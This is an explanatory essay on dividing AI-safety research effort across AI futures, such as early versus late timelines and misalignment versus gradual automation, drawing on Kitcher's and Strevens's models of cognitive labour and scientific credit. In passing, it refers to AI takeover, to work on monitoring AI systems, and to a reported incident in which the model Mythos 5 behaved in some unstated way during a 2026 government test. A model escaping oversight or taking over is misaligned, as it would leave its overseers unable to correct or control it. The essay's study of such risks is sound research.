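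Levin's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. It would make a person 40 per cent more effective from 2029 until the end of 2036, but she would lose two years of work. Without leverage, the degree narrowly wins, with 63 points of importance against 60. With a multiplier of 3 for the first two years, it loses by 63 to 90. The break-even multiplier is only 1.2, so a slight advantage for early work makes the degree a bad choice in this example. The break-even point would be even lower for an older student with fewer years left to use the degree.

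The weighted shares are less reliable as a plan for the whole field. With logarithmic returns, they would be the best division of effort if the multipliers left out neglect. But Levin sets the early multiplier high mainly because work on early dates is neglected and because near-term work is easier to target. His multipliers therefore describe what the next person would add given the field's current division, and the early one should fall as more people move to early dates. Levin isn't sure that the current division is far from the one his numbers imply.

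### Broad timelines

Ord recently returned to the subject to argue for "broad timelines". He thinks that nobody has enough evidence to narrow the arrival of transformative AI to a few years, and that people should plan for the whole range. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

This range weakens the case for slow projects less than one might expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one in five chance that AI will arrive sooner. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for early AI and for how neglected the field is now.

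Ord wants the community to plan its work as a portfolio. He thinks governments and the wider world should do more to prepare for early AI, but that the people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against it and be betting on it. Their portfolio should also include work that takes longer, such as founding organisations and building new fields, and should allow for different leading companies, technology and politics in 2035. Delaney agrees with Ord about the breadth of the uncertainty, but finds the reasons for early dates slightly stronger. He suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. He calls this very simplistic, and if everyone followed it, the field would neglect both very early and very late AI.

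Greenblatt replied to Ord in the comments that most people should still focus on early dates. He gave AI a 25 per cent chance of automating all AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. He also thought that early dates offer more leverage, and that work aimed at early dates carries over to later ones better than the reverse. This last point could justify focusing on early dates even for someone who shares Ord's probabilities.

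### How transfer changes the best spread

Transfer is the degree to which work done for one scenario is useful in another. Suppose early AI has 30 per cent of the total weight (probability times leverage), late AI has the other 70 per cent, and returns are logarithmic. The best share of effort for the early date then depends on how much of the work carries over:

| Early work that helps if AI is late | Late work that helps if AI is early | Best share for the early date |
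|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 70% | 20% | 83% |

If work carries over equally well in both directions, more effort should shift to the date with more weight, because that work also gives some protection for the other date. At 50 per cent each way, nobody should work specifically on the early date. But if early work carries over much better than late work, most people should aim early, even though early AI has less than half the weight. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on how much better early work carries over, and he offered only his impression of that.

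Few estimates are available to test this. Cook guessed in 2022 that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. If work aimed at late AI were no use for early AI, that range would put the best share of effort for early AI between 30 and 43 per cent, a much smaller shift than Greenblatt's argument requires. More research should carry over to 2035 than to 2050, and Cook spent perhaps five minutes on each estimate.

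People and resources also carry over. Taylor and MacAskill point out that urgent work on early AI builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI comes late. In his 2014 essay, Ord made a similar case for money, political influence and supporters, which people can redirect once they know what they need. Levin says the master's degree would also still be quite useful if AI came after 2028. He sees less value in research aimed at late AI, because researchers have to guess what that AI will be like.

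*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, argues the opposite. If AI comes early, people could hand unfinished research to AI systems, and they could give those systems much better instructions with a half-developed theory than with none. Even work that would otherwise have no practical use for decades could then become useful quickly. The main example is the theory of how rational agents make decisions, which has few immediate applications.

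Commenters raised several problems with this. People would have to trust the AI that finished the work, and whoever controlled the computing power would have to think the topic worth pursuing. One commenter guessed that early AI would still make such research about ten times less useful. Another asked whether the argument covers brain emulation, or whether emulation needs so much superhuman help that a human head start would hardly matter. Nobody gave a clear answer, but if other AI comes first, the value of today's emulation research depends heavily on the answer.

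Work aimed at early AI can even do harm if AI arrives later. One commenter, replying to Greenblatt, argued that AI companies use the possibility of early AI to justify racing ahead, which makes things worse if there was more time. Cotton-Barratt worried that a field that loudly prepares for early AI may lose credibility if it doesn't come, and then find it harder to get attention for later dates.

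Work on one AI future probably also carries over quite unevenly to the others. Making AI systems do what their owners want is central to preventing misalignment, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every system did what its owners wanted. Keeping people in charge of important institutions should help against gradual automation, and perhaps somewhat against a takeover.

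### Why people with the same beliefs should specialise

Skill affects a person's best choice as leverage does, by multiplying what she can do in each scenario. An employee of an AI company might produce six units of work a year on early dates or three on late ones, while a student might produce one or four. If both consider early and late dates equally important and each divides the year evenly, together they produce 3.5 units on each. If the employee works only on early dates and the student only on late ones, they produce six units on early dates and four on late ones.

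A community could apply this to everyone by ranking people by how much better they are at work aimed at early AI dates than at work aimed at late ones. It would assign people to early dates from the top of the list until the next person would do equally good work on either. If AI then began to look more likely to come early, only the people near the cut-off would need to switch, even if everyone else had also changed their minds about the date.

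Delaney recommends this kind of specialisation even among people with identical forecasts. Heecommends that people inside leading AI companies or in key government posts focus more on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. Topics also suit different dates. Work on a company's internal policies can produce results very soon, and American government policy matters for nearly any date, but policy in China and in middle-sized powers matters more if AI takes longer. According to Forethought, detailed plans based on existing safety techniques also suit early dates, while support for politicians at the start of their careers suits later ones.

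The same reasoning applies to the choice between misalignment and gradual automation. With the rough headcounts of 600 and 30, odds of ten to one and square-root returns, the average newcomer does 45 per cent as much good on gradual automation as on misalignment. But an economist who is three times as productive on gradual automation would do 34 per cent more good there. A machine-learning engineer with the same beliefs should probably still choose misalignment.

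## The best division for a community and the pull of the favourite

Each researcher chooses a topic, but nobody chooses how the community as a whole divides its effort. The topic that looks best to one careful researcher tends to look best to the others too. Kitcher seems to have been the first to model this problem formally, comparing the best division for the community with the division that results when each member acts reasonably.

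The planning half of the problem is older. In 1879 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a note that Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes as an economic model of choosing research projects. According to Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Peirce was advising a real planner, a superintendent who had to divide resources among scientists. Kitcher starts with an imaginary planner, a "philosopher-monarch", and then asks how a community would manage without one.

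### The molecule and the formula

In Kitcher's story, a group of chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays and use the pictures to rule out structures, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance. The chemists are all reasonable, so they all use X-rays. They "are still working on the problem" because only model-building could have solved it.

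A planner with N chemists would put n of them on X-rays and the other N − n on model-building, choosing n to maximise the chance that one of the methods succeeds. That requires a return function for each method. Kitcher's simpler one is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the chance that method i would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly the method's chance of success rises towards pᵢ as effort increases. With k = 0.1, each extra chemist closes about 9.5 per cent of the remaining gap, so ten chemists bring the chance of success to 63 per cent of pᵢ and thirty bring it to 95 per cent.

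Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the two chances simply add up. He says this only simplifies the algebra. As with the allocation rule for AI scenarios, the best division makes the next person equally valuable on both methods, which means p₁ke^(−kn) = p₂ke^(−k(N−n)). Solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

The community should divide only when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Otherwise, everyone should use the better method. So there is more reason to divide when the workforce (N) is large, when the methods respond quickly to effort (k is large), and when their prospects (p₁ and p₂) are similar.

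For AI futures, pᵢ becomes the chance that scenario i occurs, and the bracket becomes the chance that research on it is ready in time. The sum is then the chance that researchers are prepared for the scenario that occurs. If both scenarios can occur together, the sum is the expected number that occur with research ready, and the same n maximises it. The bracket approaches 1 as people are added, which assumes that enough research would always succeed. For a scenario that may have no remedy, pᵢ has to be the chance that the scenario occurs and a remedy exists.

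For 100 researchers, k = 0.1, and two scenarios with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the formula gives n = 50 + 5.5, or about 55 people on the likelier scenario and 45 on the other.

| On the likelier scenario | On the other | Chance of being prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.726 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.783 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.795 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.795 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.200 |

The first ten people to leave the favourite produce almost two thirds of the possible gain. After that, the exact numbers matter less and less, so a planner can get most of the gain by making sure that some people work on the less likely scenario.

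Kitcher makes a related calculation for the phlogiston chemists. If they all work on the likelier theory, they gain u₁ if it is true and lose u₁ if it is false. If they give both theories enough people, they gain a smaller amount, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its current problems, which has probability p. With q₁ and q₂ as the probabilities of the two theories, dividing is better when pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁. At odds of 51 to 49, the right-hand side is 0.02u₁, so if u₂ is half of u₁, any p above 4 per cent is enough. At odds of 90 to 10, with the same u₂, no p would be enough. Putting everyone on the favourite is a mistake in his opening example largely because the two theories are almost equally probable.

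### What happens as the field grows

In the example, the first 11 researchers should all work on the likelier scenario. By then, adding another person to it is a third as valuable as it was at the start, which cancels its advantage in probability, so everyone who arrives later should be split equally between the two. The likelier scenario should therefore always have 11 more people than the other, but its share shrinks as the field grows. It should get 77 per cent of 20 people, 61 per cent of 50, and only just over half of 1,000.

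This drift towards an even split conflicts with the earlier result for logarithmic returns, where odds of three to one call for a three-to-one split at any size. It arises because Kitcher's curve levels off. The curvature, measured as for the earlier return functions, is kn, so it rises with the number of people on a scenario. Returns diminish like a square root with five people, like a logarithm with ten, and far more steeply than either with 55. If real fields keep opening up new questions as they grow, as Cotton-Barratt expected, the drift is mostly a product of Kitcher's formula.

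An even split also requires both scenarios to respond equally quickly to research. If the less likely one responds half as fast (k = 0.05), the best division puts about 45 of the 100 people on the more likely scenario and 55 on the other. In a very large field, the shares depend almost entirely on how hard the scenarios are to prepare for, and hardly at all on how likely they are.

This matters because AI systems could make the field very large. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a deployment of about 10,000 AI researchers, in which a few hundred lead agents compete for computing power and direct groups of about a hundred others. The deployment's main task has been to improve the training of language models. If similar labour became available for studying AI futures, and if returns there saturate, most of it should go to scenarios that now seem too unlikely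 to study.

But the formula treats each worker as an independent attempt, and agents tend to have the same ideas, so ten thousand agents may count as far fewer than ten thousand workers. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. If each agent is a hundredth as effective as a human researcher, 10,000 of them are equivalent to the 100 people in the example and should also divide 55 to 45. If only 5 per cent of their work is also distinct, they are equivalent to five people, who should all work on the favourite.

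Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that when 12 leading models from four providers proposed hypotheses in materials science and biology, asking several models added little variety compared with asking a single model repeatedly. The sixteen agents in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) did follow quite different strategies, but they still arrived at the same leading materials. They were also not sixteen independent attempts, because every agent inherited the same incomplete database entry.

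*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for communities of differently built models, because one model may get past a point where another gets stuck. Asaria and colleagues rely more on assigned roles, and some of their lead agents are "mavericks" that avoid approaches others have taken. Even so, when the human in charge asked for better training methods without naming any, the labs' work converged on a single technique, growing a large model out of a smaller one.

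### When a small group achieves almost nothing

On Kitcher's first curve, the first researcher on a topic is always the most productive. For work that needs a critical mass, he uses an S-shaped curve:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3n² − 2n³/kN)/(k²N²) for n below kN, and pᵢ from there on

The letter k has changed its meaning. It is now the share of the workforce needed to exhaust a method, so a high k means a slow response. With the same 100 people and the same probabilities, the best divisions are:

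| k | People needed to exhaust a scenario | Best division | Chance of being prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | at least 30 on each | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 56 to 44 | 0.757 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 74 to 26 | 0.640 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 86 to 14 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 to 0 | 0.600 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 100 to 0 | 0.444 |

When k is below 1/2, the community has enough people to exhaust both scenarios and should do so. When k is between 1/2 and 1, it can exhaust only one, but it should stop a little short of that because the last few people on the favourite add almost nothing. The benefit of dividing shrinks quickly in this range, to only one percentage point at k = 0.9. Once k reaches 1, everyone should work on the favourite, even if there aren't enough people to exhaust it, because two small groups together achieve no more than one group of their combined size would on equally promising work.

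A token group is therefore a weak hedge. At k = 0.8, assigning one person to the less likely scenario raises the chance of being prepared by less than 0.01 percentage points, and assigning five raises it by about 0.2 points. On the first curve, with k = 0.1, five people would raise it by nearly 8 points.

The difference matters for gradual automation, which has perhaps 30 researchers. If it took 300 people to exhaust the topic and returns were S-shaped, those 30 would have realised about 3 per cent of its potential, and the next 30 would add nearly three times as much. Slow progress so far would then be a reason to expand the group, though to outsiders it would look like a reason to give up.

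S-shaped returns can also trap a community on the wrong scenario. Suppose all 100 people work on the scenario with a 0.2 probability, perhaps because it used to look more likely. If exhausting either scenario takes 150 people, their chance of being prepared is 0.148. Moving everyone to the other scenario would raise that chance to 0.444, but the first person to move would lower it, because one person working there alone achieves almost nothing. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes a similar result by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf. When a theory becomes more useful as more scientists adopt it, a community can lock into an inferior one, and whether new evidence leads scientists to abandon it depends on how many have already adopted it.

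### How far the premises hold

Kitcher assumes that the planner knows every chance of success. He defends this as an idealisation of rough everyday judgements, such as that too many people are using a method or that a few people will get nowhere. In his first model, errors about the odds do little harm. If the planner in the example wrongly believed the odds were nine to one instead of three to one, she would divide the researchers 61 to 39 and lower the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

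An error in k does much more harm. If the true value were 0.01, putting everyone on the favourite would be best, with a 0.379 chance of being prepared, while a 55 to 45 division would give only 0.326. Nobody has measured k for research on any AI future. People who agree about the odds can easily disagree about k without noticing, because most of them have never had to put a number on it.

Kitcher assumes a fixed workforce, but calls this assumption "surely unreasonable". The size of a field depends on how attractive other fields are, and ultimately on how much a society wants to spend on knowledge. In AI safety it also depends on computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its growing supply of computing power among safety research, research on more capable AI, and customers. It finds that extra computing power for safety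 adds relatively little when much of the progress on safety would happen without it. So more computing power doesn't always mean a proportionally larger N.

New topics can also bring in new people. A labour economist who starts to study gradual automation probably wouldn't have studied misalignment otherwise, so her choice doesn't reduce the effort spent on misalignment. Her work on automation should instead be compared with what she would have done in labour economics.

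Kitcher assumes that chemists can switch between methods without difficulty, which Viola calls the "Painless Transferability Assumption". Changing theories may take little effort, but learning a new kind of empirical work can take weeks or months, and some people never really convert. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, compare fields to rival computer platforms. A newcomer has to learn a field's techniques, get to know its people and work out which puzzles they care about. The more people already use a platform, the harder it is for a new one to compete.

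The time lost to retraining doesn't always favour keeping researchers on their current topic. If AI were two years away and retraining took one year, a researcher who switched would do half as much work on her new topic. In the example with k = 0.1, the best number of people on the less likely scenario would then rise from 45 to 55. The favourite has so many people that losing some makes little difference, and the other topic needs more people if each does half as much work. With slower returns (k = 0.02), the number falls from about 23 to 7, as expected.

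Viola concludes that the best time to influence the division is before people specialise, through doctoral programmes and hiring. Early choices then tend to persist, because professors hire people who work the way they do. Funders can have a similar effect. The European Commission put a very large sum into the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a human brain on computers. In July 2014, almost 800 scientists signed an open letter of protest. Many thought a realistic simulation was premature and feared for other kinds of brain research. The Commission came fairly close to being a philosopher-monarch who divides the work for a whole field, and its critics thought it had misjudged the odds.

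AI researchers can change topics much more easily than human researchers can. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that keeps alternative research plans open and moves effort among them as results come in. The system matched or outperformed a comparison system on the same budget while making fewer attempts. Kitcher's planner, by contrast, divides the workforce once and never revises it. A community that can revise easily has less need to get the initial division right, but it still needs someone working on each topic to produce the results that guide its revisions.

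The deepest objection to Kitcher's model is that nobody can know the return functions before doing the research. *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (Shaw 2018) argues that the model depends on a "projection postulate", the assumption that people can predict the content of future research reasonably well. Shaw's case against this assumption draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that people learn what an idea is worth only by pursuing it, and usually drop it before they find out. Ptolemy, for example, thought it was ridiculous that the earth might move. In 1910, somebody who wanted to understand the climate would have had no reason to fund work on the radiation of hot bodies, which then seemed to matter only for quantum theory.

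Part of this argument is that a line of research that looks worse over five years may be better over fifty, and nobody can forecast fifty years of research. Shaw allows an exception for urgent problems, where a community needs results by a certain date. Most research on AI futures is urgent in this way, because preparing for a scenario is worth much less once it has arrived. So the long-term argument is weaker here than in physics.

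Shaw also finds a partial answer in Peirce's *Economy of Research*, which argues that as knowledge becomes fuller, its value grows more slowly while its cost grows faster. Shaw thinks people can anticipate this pattern within an established research programme, where they already agree on methods and on what counts as a result, though he admits that the evidence is messy. Misalignment has several such programmes, while gradual automation has hardly any. A planner who trusts only predictable research will therefore favour misalignment, regardless of which scenario is likelier or worse.

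Expert reviewers may lean the same way. In an analysis of 32,546 applications to the American National Institutes of Health that Shaw cites, a proposal's novelty contributed only 1.4 points to its score, while its significance contributed 6.7. Shaw tentatively suggests rejecting the obvious cranks and choosing among the remaining proposals by lottery. In the two-scenario example, if each of the 100 people tossed a coin to pick a scenario, their chance of being prepared would average 0.794, almost exactly the optimum. But if the lottery also included eight scenarios that could never happen, the average would fall to about 0.49, which is worse than putting everyone on the favourite. The lottery therefore needs good screening, which requires predicting which AI futures are impossible.

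### Would reasonable people spread out anyway?

Whether individuals' choices depart from the best division for the community depends on what counts as a reasonable choice, and Kitcher tries several versions. If people judge topics only on their merits, they all choose the favourite. The same happens if each person wants to be working on whatever succeeds and ignores what everyone else is doing. If each person knows what the others are doing, the pull of the favourite gets stronger. In the example, once five people work on the likelier scenario, its chance of success is higher than the other could reach with any number of people, so the next person to choose joins them.

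The obvious reply is that she should instead ask how much difference she would make. If all 100 people are on the favourite and one leaves, the chance of being prepared for it falls by about three in a million. Her work on the other scenario adds 1.9 percentage points, more than 6,000 times as much. If newcomers arrive one at a time and each asks this question, the first 11 choose the favourite, later ones split equally between the two, and the field reaches the planner's optimum without prizes or orders.

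Kitcher considered a version of this reply and complained that it makes the discrepancy vanish "by the magic of redefinition". In his view, it adds to the meaning of rationality an "altruistic ideal" that philosophers had not traditionally included. He preferred to ask what imperfectly altruistic people would do, including those who mainly want to win a prize. His complaint is fair for chemists but weaker for people who study AI futures, since many of them entered the field to prevent harm and already try to work out what one more person would add. If they still crowd onto a favourite, poor information is at least as plausible an explanation as selfishness.

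The reply works only if people have quite a lot of information, including the current headcounts and a rough idea of the curve, and it also seems to require them to take turns. If all 100 noticed the empty scenario and moved at once, their chance of being prepared would drop to 0.2. They could easily avoid this by drawing lots. If each person had a 55 per cent chance of working on the likelier scenario, the average chance of being prepared would still be 0.795. S-shaped returns are a more serious problem, because nobody has much reason to move to the empty scenario alone.

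Disagreement may achieve some of what this kind of reasoning would. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Viola quotes, pointed out that scientists don't always agree on the odds, so they might spread out even if each pursued the route they thought most promising. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers fits this, since each of its named scenarios had at least one respondent who considered it by far the most likely. But the field then divides according to how many people favour each scenario, which may be very different from how likely each scenario is. A scenario that everyone gives a 10 per cent chance gets no researchers, because it is nobody's favourite.

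## Credit, prizes and the priority rule

Researchers who want credit can still have reason to work on a scenario that is nobody's favourite, because they would share the credit with fewer people. This is why Kitcher was hopeful about scientists who chase fame.

### Sharing the prize

Kitcher imagines a second community of chemists working on the same molecule, all of them "ruthless egoists" who want the prize for finding its structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of the prize is her method's chance of success with n users, pᵢ(n), divided by n. She switches if the other method would give her better odds once she has joined it, and the switching stops when nobody can improve their odds by moving.

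If both methods have enough people to come close to their full potential, the odds per head are equal when p₁/n = p₂/(N − n), which gives

n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂)

So prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the prospects of the methods.

In the example with 100 researchers, k = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, suppose everyone starts on the likelier scenario. Each person then has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. The first to leave would have a 1.9 per cent chance, so she moves, and others follow. The formula predicts a split of 75 to 25, but 25 people would still have some chance of failing on the less likely scenario, so the movement stops at 77 to 23. The chance of being prepared is then 0.780, compared with 0.600 when everyone works on the likelier scenario and 0.795 at the planner's best division, so self-interest alone achieves 92 per cent of the possible gain.

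The remaining gap exists because prize-seekers compare averages, while a planner compares what one more person adds. With researchers split 77 to 23, another person leaving the favourite would raise the community's chance by 0.19 percentage points, but her own chance of the prize would fall from 0.78 to 0.76 per cent. If she stays, she adds almost nothing to work on the crowded scenario but has the same chance of the prize as everyone else there, and her chance comes mostly from reducing theirs.

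This gap depends on the return function. With square-root returns, the average return per person is always twice what the next person adds, so prize-seekers who equalise average returns across scenarios also equalise marginal returns, and they divide themselves exactly as a planner would. On Kitcher's curve, which levels off, they overcrowd the more likely scenario, and small fields do worst. In the example, a planner would send the 12th researcher to the less likely scenario, but no prize-seeker goes there until the field has 30 people.

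S-shaped returns can stop people from leaving the favourite at all. Suppose it takes 20 people to exhaust either scenario. The first person to leave the favourite would cut her chance of the prize from 0.6 to 0.15 per cent, because one person working alone achieves little. So everyone stays, even though a split of 75 to 25 would also be stable and would raise the chance of being prepared from 0.6 to 0.8.

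Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory. When a director changes methods, the graduate students have to follow, so several people move at once. In this example a laboratory of five is enough, because each member would have a 0.625 per cent chance of the prize, slightly better than before. Other people would then gain by joining them one at a time until there were 25. A laboratory of four would not switch. The groups that study gradual automation are about this size, and nobody knows whether they are above or below the threshold for their topic.

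### Why only the first discovery counts

Kitcher's prize goes to somebody in the successful group, and he doesn't discuss why science should reward only whoever succeeds first. The philosopher Michael Strevens took up that question in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule is the custom of giving the credit for a discovery to the person who makes it first. Strevens defends the rule as a way of directing scientists to the right projects, though it can seem harsh, since a team that finishes a week late may have worked just as hard and as well.

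Strevens starts from the fact that scientists choose projects partly for the credit they expect, so a community that changes how it awards credit also changes who works on what. One scheme gives each scientist credit according to how much she adds to her project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, report that Strevens calls this scheme Marge. It spreads people out, but it also rewards successes that come after a rival project has found the answer. In the cases Strevens considers typical of science, these late successes are worth very little to society. A weaker project's successes are more likely to be late, because its stronger rival will often have succeeded too. The priority rule gives no credit for late successes, which makes the weaker project less attractive and moves some of its people to the stronger one.

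*Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) uses return functions that show how large this effect might be. It assumes 100 scientists and two projects, either or both of which can succeed. With n people, the stronger project succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the weaker one with probability n/(n + 50), so they need 10 and 50 people respectively for an even chance. The table assumes that scientists within a project share its credit according to what each adds.

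| Who gets credit | On the stronger project | On the weaker project | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success (Marge) | 39 | 61 | 0.908 |
| First success only, either project equally likely to be first | 43 | 57 | 0.912 |
| First success only, stronger project always first | 82 | 18 | 0.920 |
| Best division | 70 | 30 | 0.922 |

The priority rule moves people in the right direction. How far it moves them depends on how often the stronger project finishes first when both succeed. Here, the rule produces the best division if the stronger project finishes first in about 92 per cent of those cases. But moving from Marge to the best division gains only 1.4 percentage points, which is a fairly modest benefit for a rule that leaves the losers with nothing.

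The argument also fails when a late success is still valuable. In the example Strevens gives in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), two cures for the same disease may help partly different patients, so having both does more good than having either alone. If the second cure earns no credit, too few people will look for it. Some duplication is also a normal drawback of hedging, as *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out. A society that sensibly runs several projects on one problem should expect that more than one will sometimes succeed.

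### What the critics found

Muldoon and Weisberg object that these models give scientists far too much information. To calculate her expected credit, a scientist has to know what everyone else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed with any given number of people. Muldoon and Weisberg used the Marge scheme to simulate 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. Each scientist could see only colleagues within a certain distance.

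In Muldoon and Weisberg's model of 500 scientists, most worked on the harder project when they had full information, as they should have. When each could see only about 37 per cent of the others, a majority chose the easier project, and below about 13 per cent nobody worked on the harder one. Each scientist underestimated how many others were working on the easier project, and so overestimated what she would add to it. Disagreement about how hard the projects were had a smaller effect, putting between 1 and 12 per cent of the scientists on the wrong project. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to make the crowding worse by making the easier project more attractive.

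These simulated scientists act, rather oddly, as if colleagues they can't see don't exist. A real scientist could assume that the rest of the field looks like the part she knows. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that her sample would be biased, since people mostly know others who work on similar things, and that she would also need to know the size of the field. These problems are smaller in AI safety than in most fields, because it is small and people publish headcounts. But those headcounts mostly group people by organisation, and they are least reliable for topics that few people work on, such as gradual automation.

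In the 100-person example, if each prize-seeker saw a third of her colleagues and ignored the rest, only a handful would work on the less likely scenario, and the chance of being prepared would be below 0.7 instead of 0.780.

*Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) makes a different criticism. The first team to report a result contributes everything only if the result is true, and often nobody checks. Journals award priority when they publish a paper, and their reviewers don't repeat the experiments. Romero cites a large project in which only about 39 per cent of psychology findings held up when other teams repeated them. The company Amgen reproduced only 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer studies, and other scientists had cited the studies it couldn't reproduce about as often as the ones it could. A scientist who repeats someone else's experiment gets little credit if it works, because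 the result isn't new, and may struggle to publish if it fails.

Romero accepts that the priority rule may spread people well across new projects, but objects that it leaves too few people to test what the others have found. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* also reports harm from rewarding priority. In its simulations, this led scientists towards smaller and less reliable studies, and giving more credit to second results reduced the damage.

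This matters for the more experimental parts of AI safety. Researchers who rebuilt the British government's July 2026 test of Mythos 5 in simulation learned a good deal about why the model had behaved as it did. Their work was worth doing even though others had reported the incident first.

Heesen defends the priority rule in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, arguing that scientists who want credit will in many cases share their results widely without being forced to. This advantage may apply mostly to finished work. In a survey of structural biologists, who study the shapes of large molecules such as proteins, 80 per cent said they rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published them.

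### Who gets the credit

Rubin and Schneider question whether credit goes to the first discoverer. Individual scientists, rather than a central office, give credit to whoever they first hear about, and that person's reputation grows once enough of them agree. The best-known computer model of residential segregation is named after Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had developed a more general version about twenty years earlier. Schelling wrote a book that many people outside the field could follow, with examples they could try on a table top. In physics, Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but most of the credit went to John Bell, who rediscovered it in 1964.

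In their model, two members of a 100-person network make the same discovery at once, and news of it spreads through personal contacts. A discoverer wins if two thirds of the network credits her. Older members tend to win because they have more contacts, even though nobody in the model is biased or more talented than anyone else. When one discoverer came from a group that had entered the field early and the other from a group that had mostly entered later, the first won 42 per cent of the contests, lost 17 per cent and tied the rest.

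Rubin and Schneider then let newcomers choose projects based partly on the chance that people like them would get credit there. A community that started at the best division of 70 to 30 soon drifted away from it. This is a good objection to the idea that the priority rule divides people precisely among projects, but the drift may do little harm to the chance of success. Under Rubin and Schneider's own return functions, putting 20 people on the wrong project lowers that chance only from 0.922 to 0.917. The unfairness to the people who lose the credit seems a more serious problem.

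*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) directly measures the penalty for coming second, using 1,611 races in which teams of structural biologists independently worked out the same molecular structure. Papers that came second got 21 per cent fewer citations and were almost 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, so credit in these races was far from winner-take-all.

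Reputation also affected the split of citations. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 per cent of them, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 per cent. This supports Rubin and Schneider's view of how credit works.

These results weaken Strevens's account, because a small penalty for coming second can't draw many more people to the stronger project. If second place earns 21 per cent less credit, the stronger project in the table attracts between 40 and 43 people, hardly more than the 39 it gets when every success earns full credit. But scientists act on what they expect, and Hill and Stein found that structural biologists expected a penalty of 59 per cent. That would put between 41 and 52 people on the stronger project, still well short of 70. Overestimating the penalty may therefore make the rule work slightly better, but Hill and Stein found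 in related work that competition led researchers to rush and produce lower-quality results.

### Credit for futures that may not happen

Most of this theory assumes that somebody eventually finds the answer and that everyone can tell. Research on AI futures rarely works that way.

The strict priority rule has little bearing on the choice between scenarios, because work on different scenarios isn't a race to the same discovery. If only one scenario can happen, only one group's preparations will be useful, regardless of which group finished first. If misalignment and gradual automation both happen, a solution to one doesn't make a solution to the other redundant. Priority could still matter within a scenario, for example between two teams developing the same way of monitoring AI systems, but only Kitcher's lottery still applies to the choice between scenarios.

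The priority rule depends on someone being able to award credit, and for misalignment research that could fail whether or not the research works. If it doesn't work, there may be nobody left to award credit. If it does, no takeover happens, and people can't easily tell whether the researchers prevented one or none was ever coming. Gradual automation has no clear date of arrival. Credit is easiest to assign for brain emulation, because a working emulation would be hard to miss, but emulation is also the least likely of the three to come first. Researchers who wanted this kind of credit would therefore favour scenarios with clear and survivable outcomes, whether or not those needed more work.

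Delay also distorts the choice. Suppose the less likely scenario in the 100-person example would be settled 15 years later than the favourite, and researchers value future credit 10 per cent less for each year they wait. The first person to leave the favourite would still triple her chance of the prize, but she would value it only about a fifth as much. So nobody would leave, and the chance of being prepared would stay at 0.600.

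Kitcher also considered people who want posterity to remember them as early champions of a theory that everyone later accepts. In his model they too divide among theories in proportion to the probabilities, which would be a good result for AI futures on most plausible return functions. But someone can champion a scenario by publishing a confident forecast, without preparing for it. Schelling's case also suggests that much of the credit would go to whoever made the scenario popular. Popularising is valuable, especially if it draws in researchers, but people who expect a bestselling author to get the credit have less reason to do the early, unglamorous research.

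For now, researchers on AI futures get credit from one another, through citations, jobs and invitations, so their credit depends on what established researchers already believe. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) models a profession whose senior members slightly favour candidates with similar beliefs, and shows that it may never arrive at the truth. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct some of these errors, but a field that studies events decades away can go much longer without a correction.

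Rubin and Schneider suggest one effect in the other direction. Scientists without good connections might avoid projects full of famous people, who would probably get the credit for any joint discovery. They present this as a possible inefficiency, because it could put too many people on unpromising work. But it could help where the favoured approach is already overcrowded.

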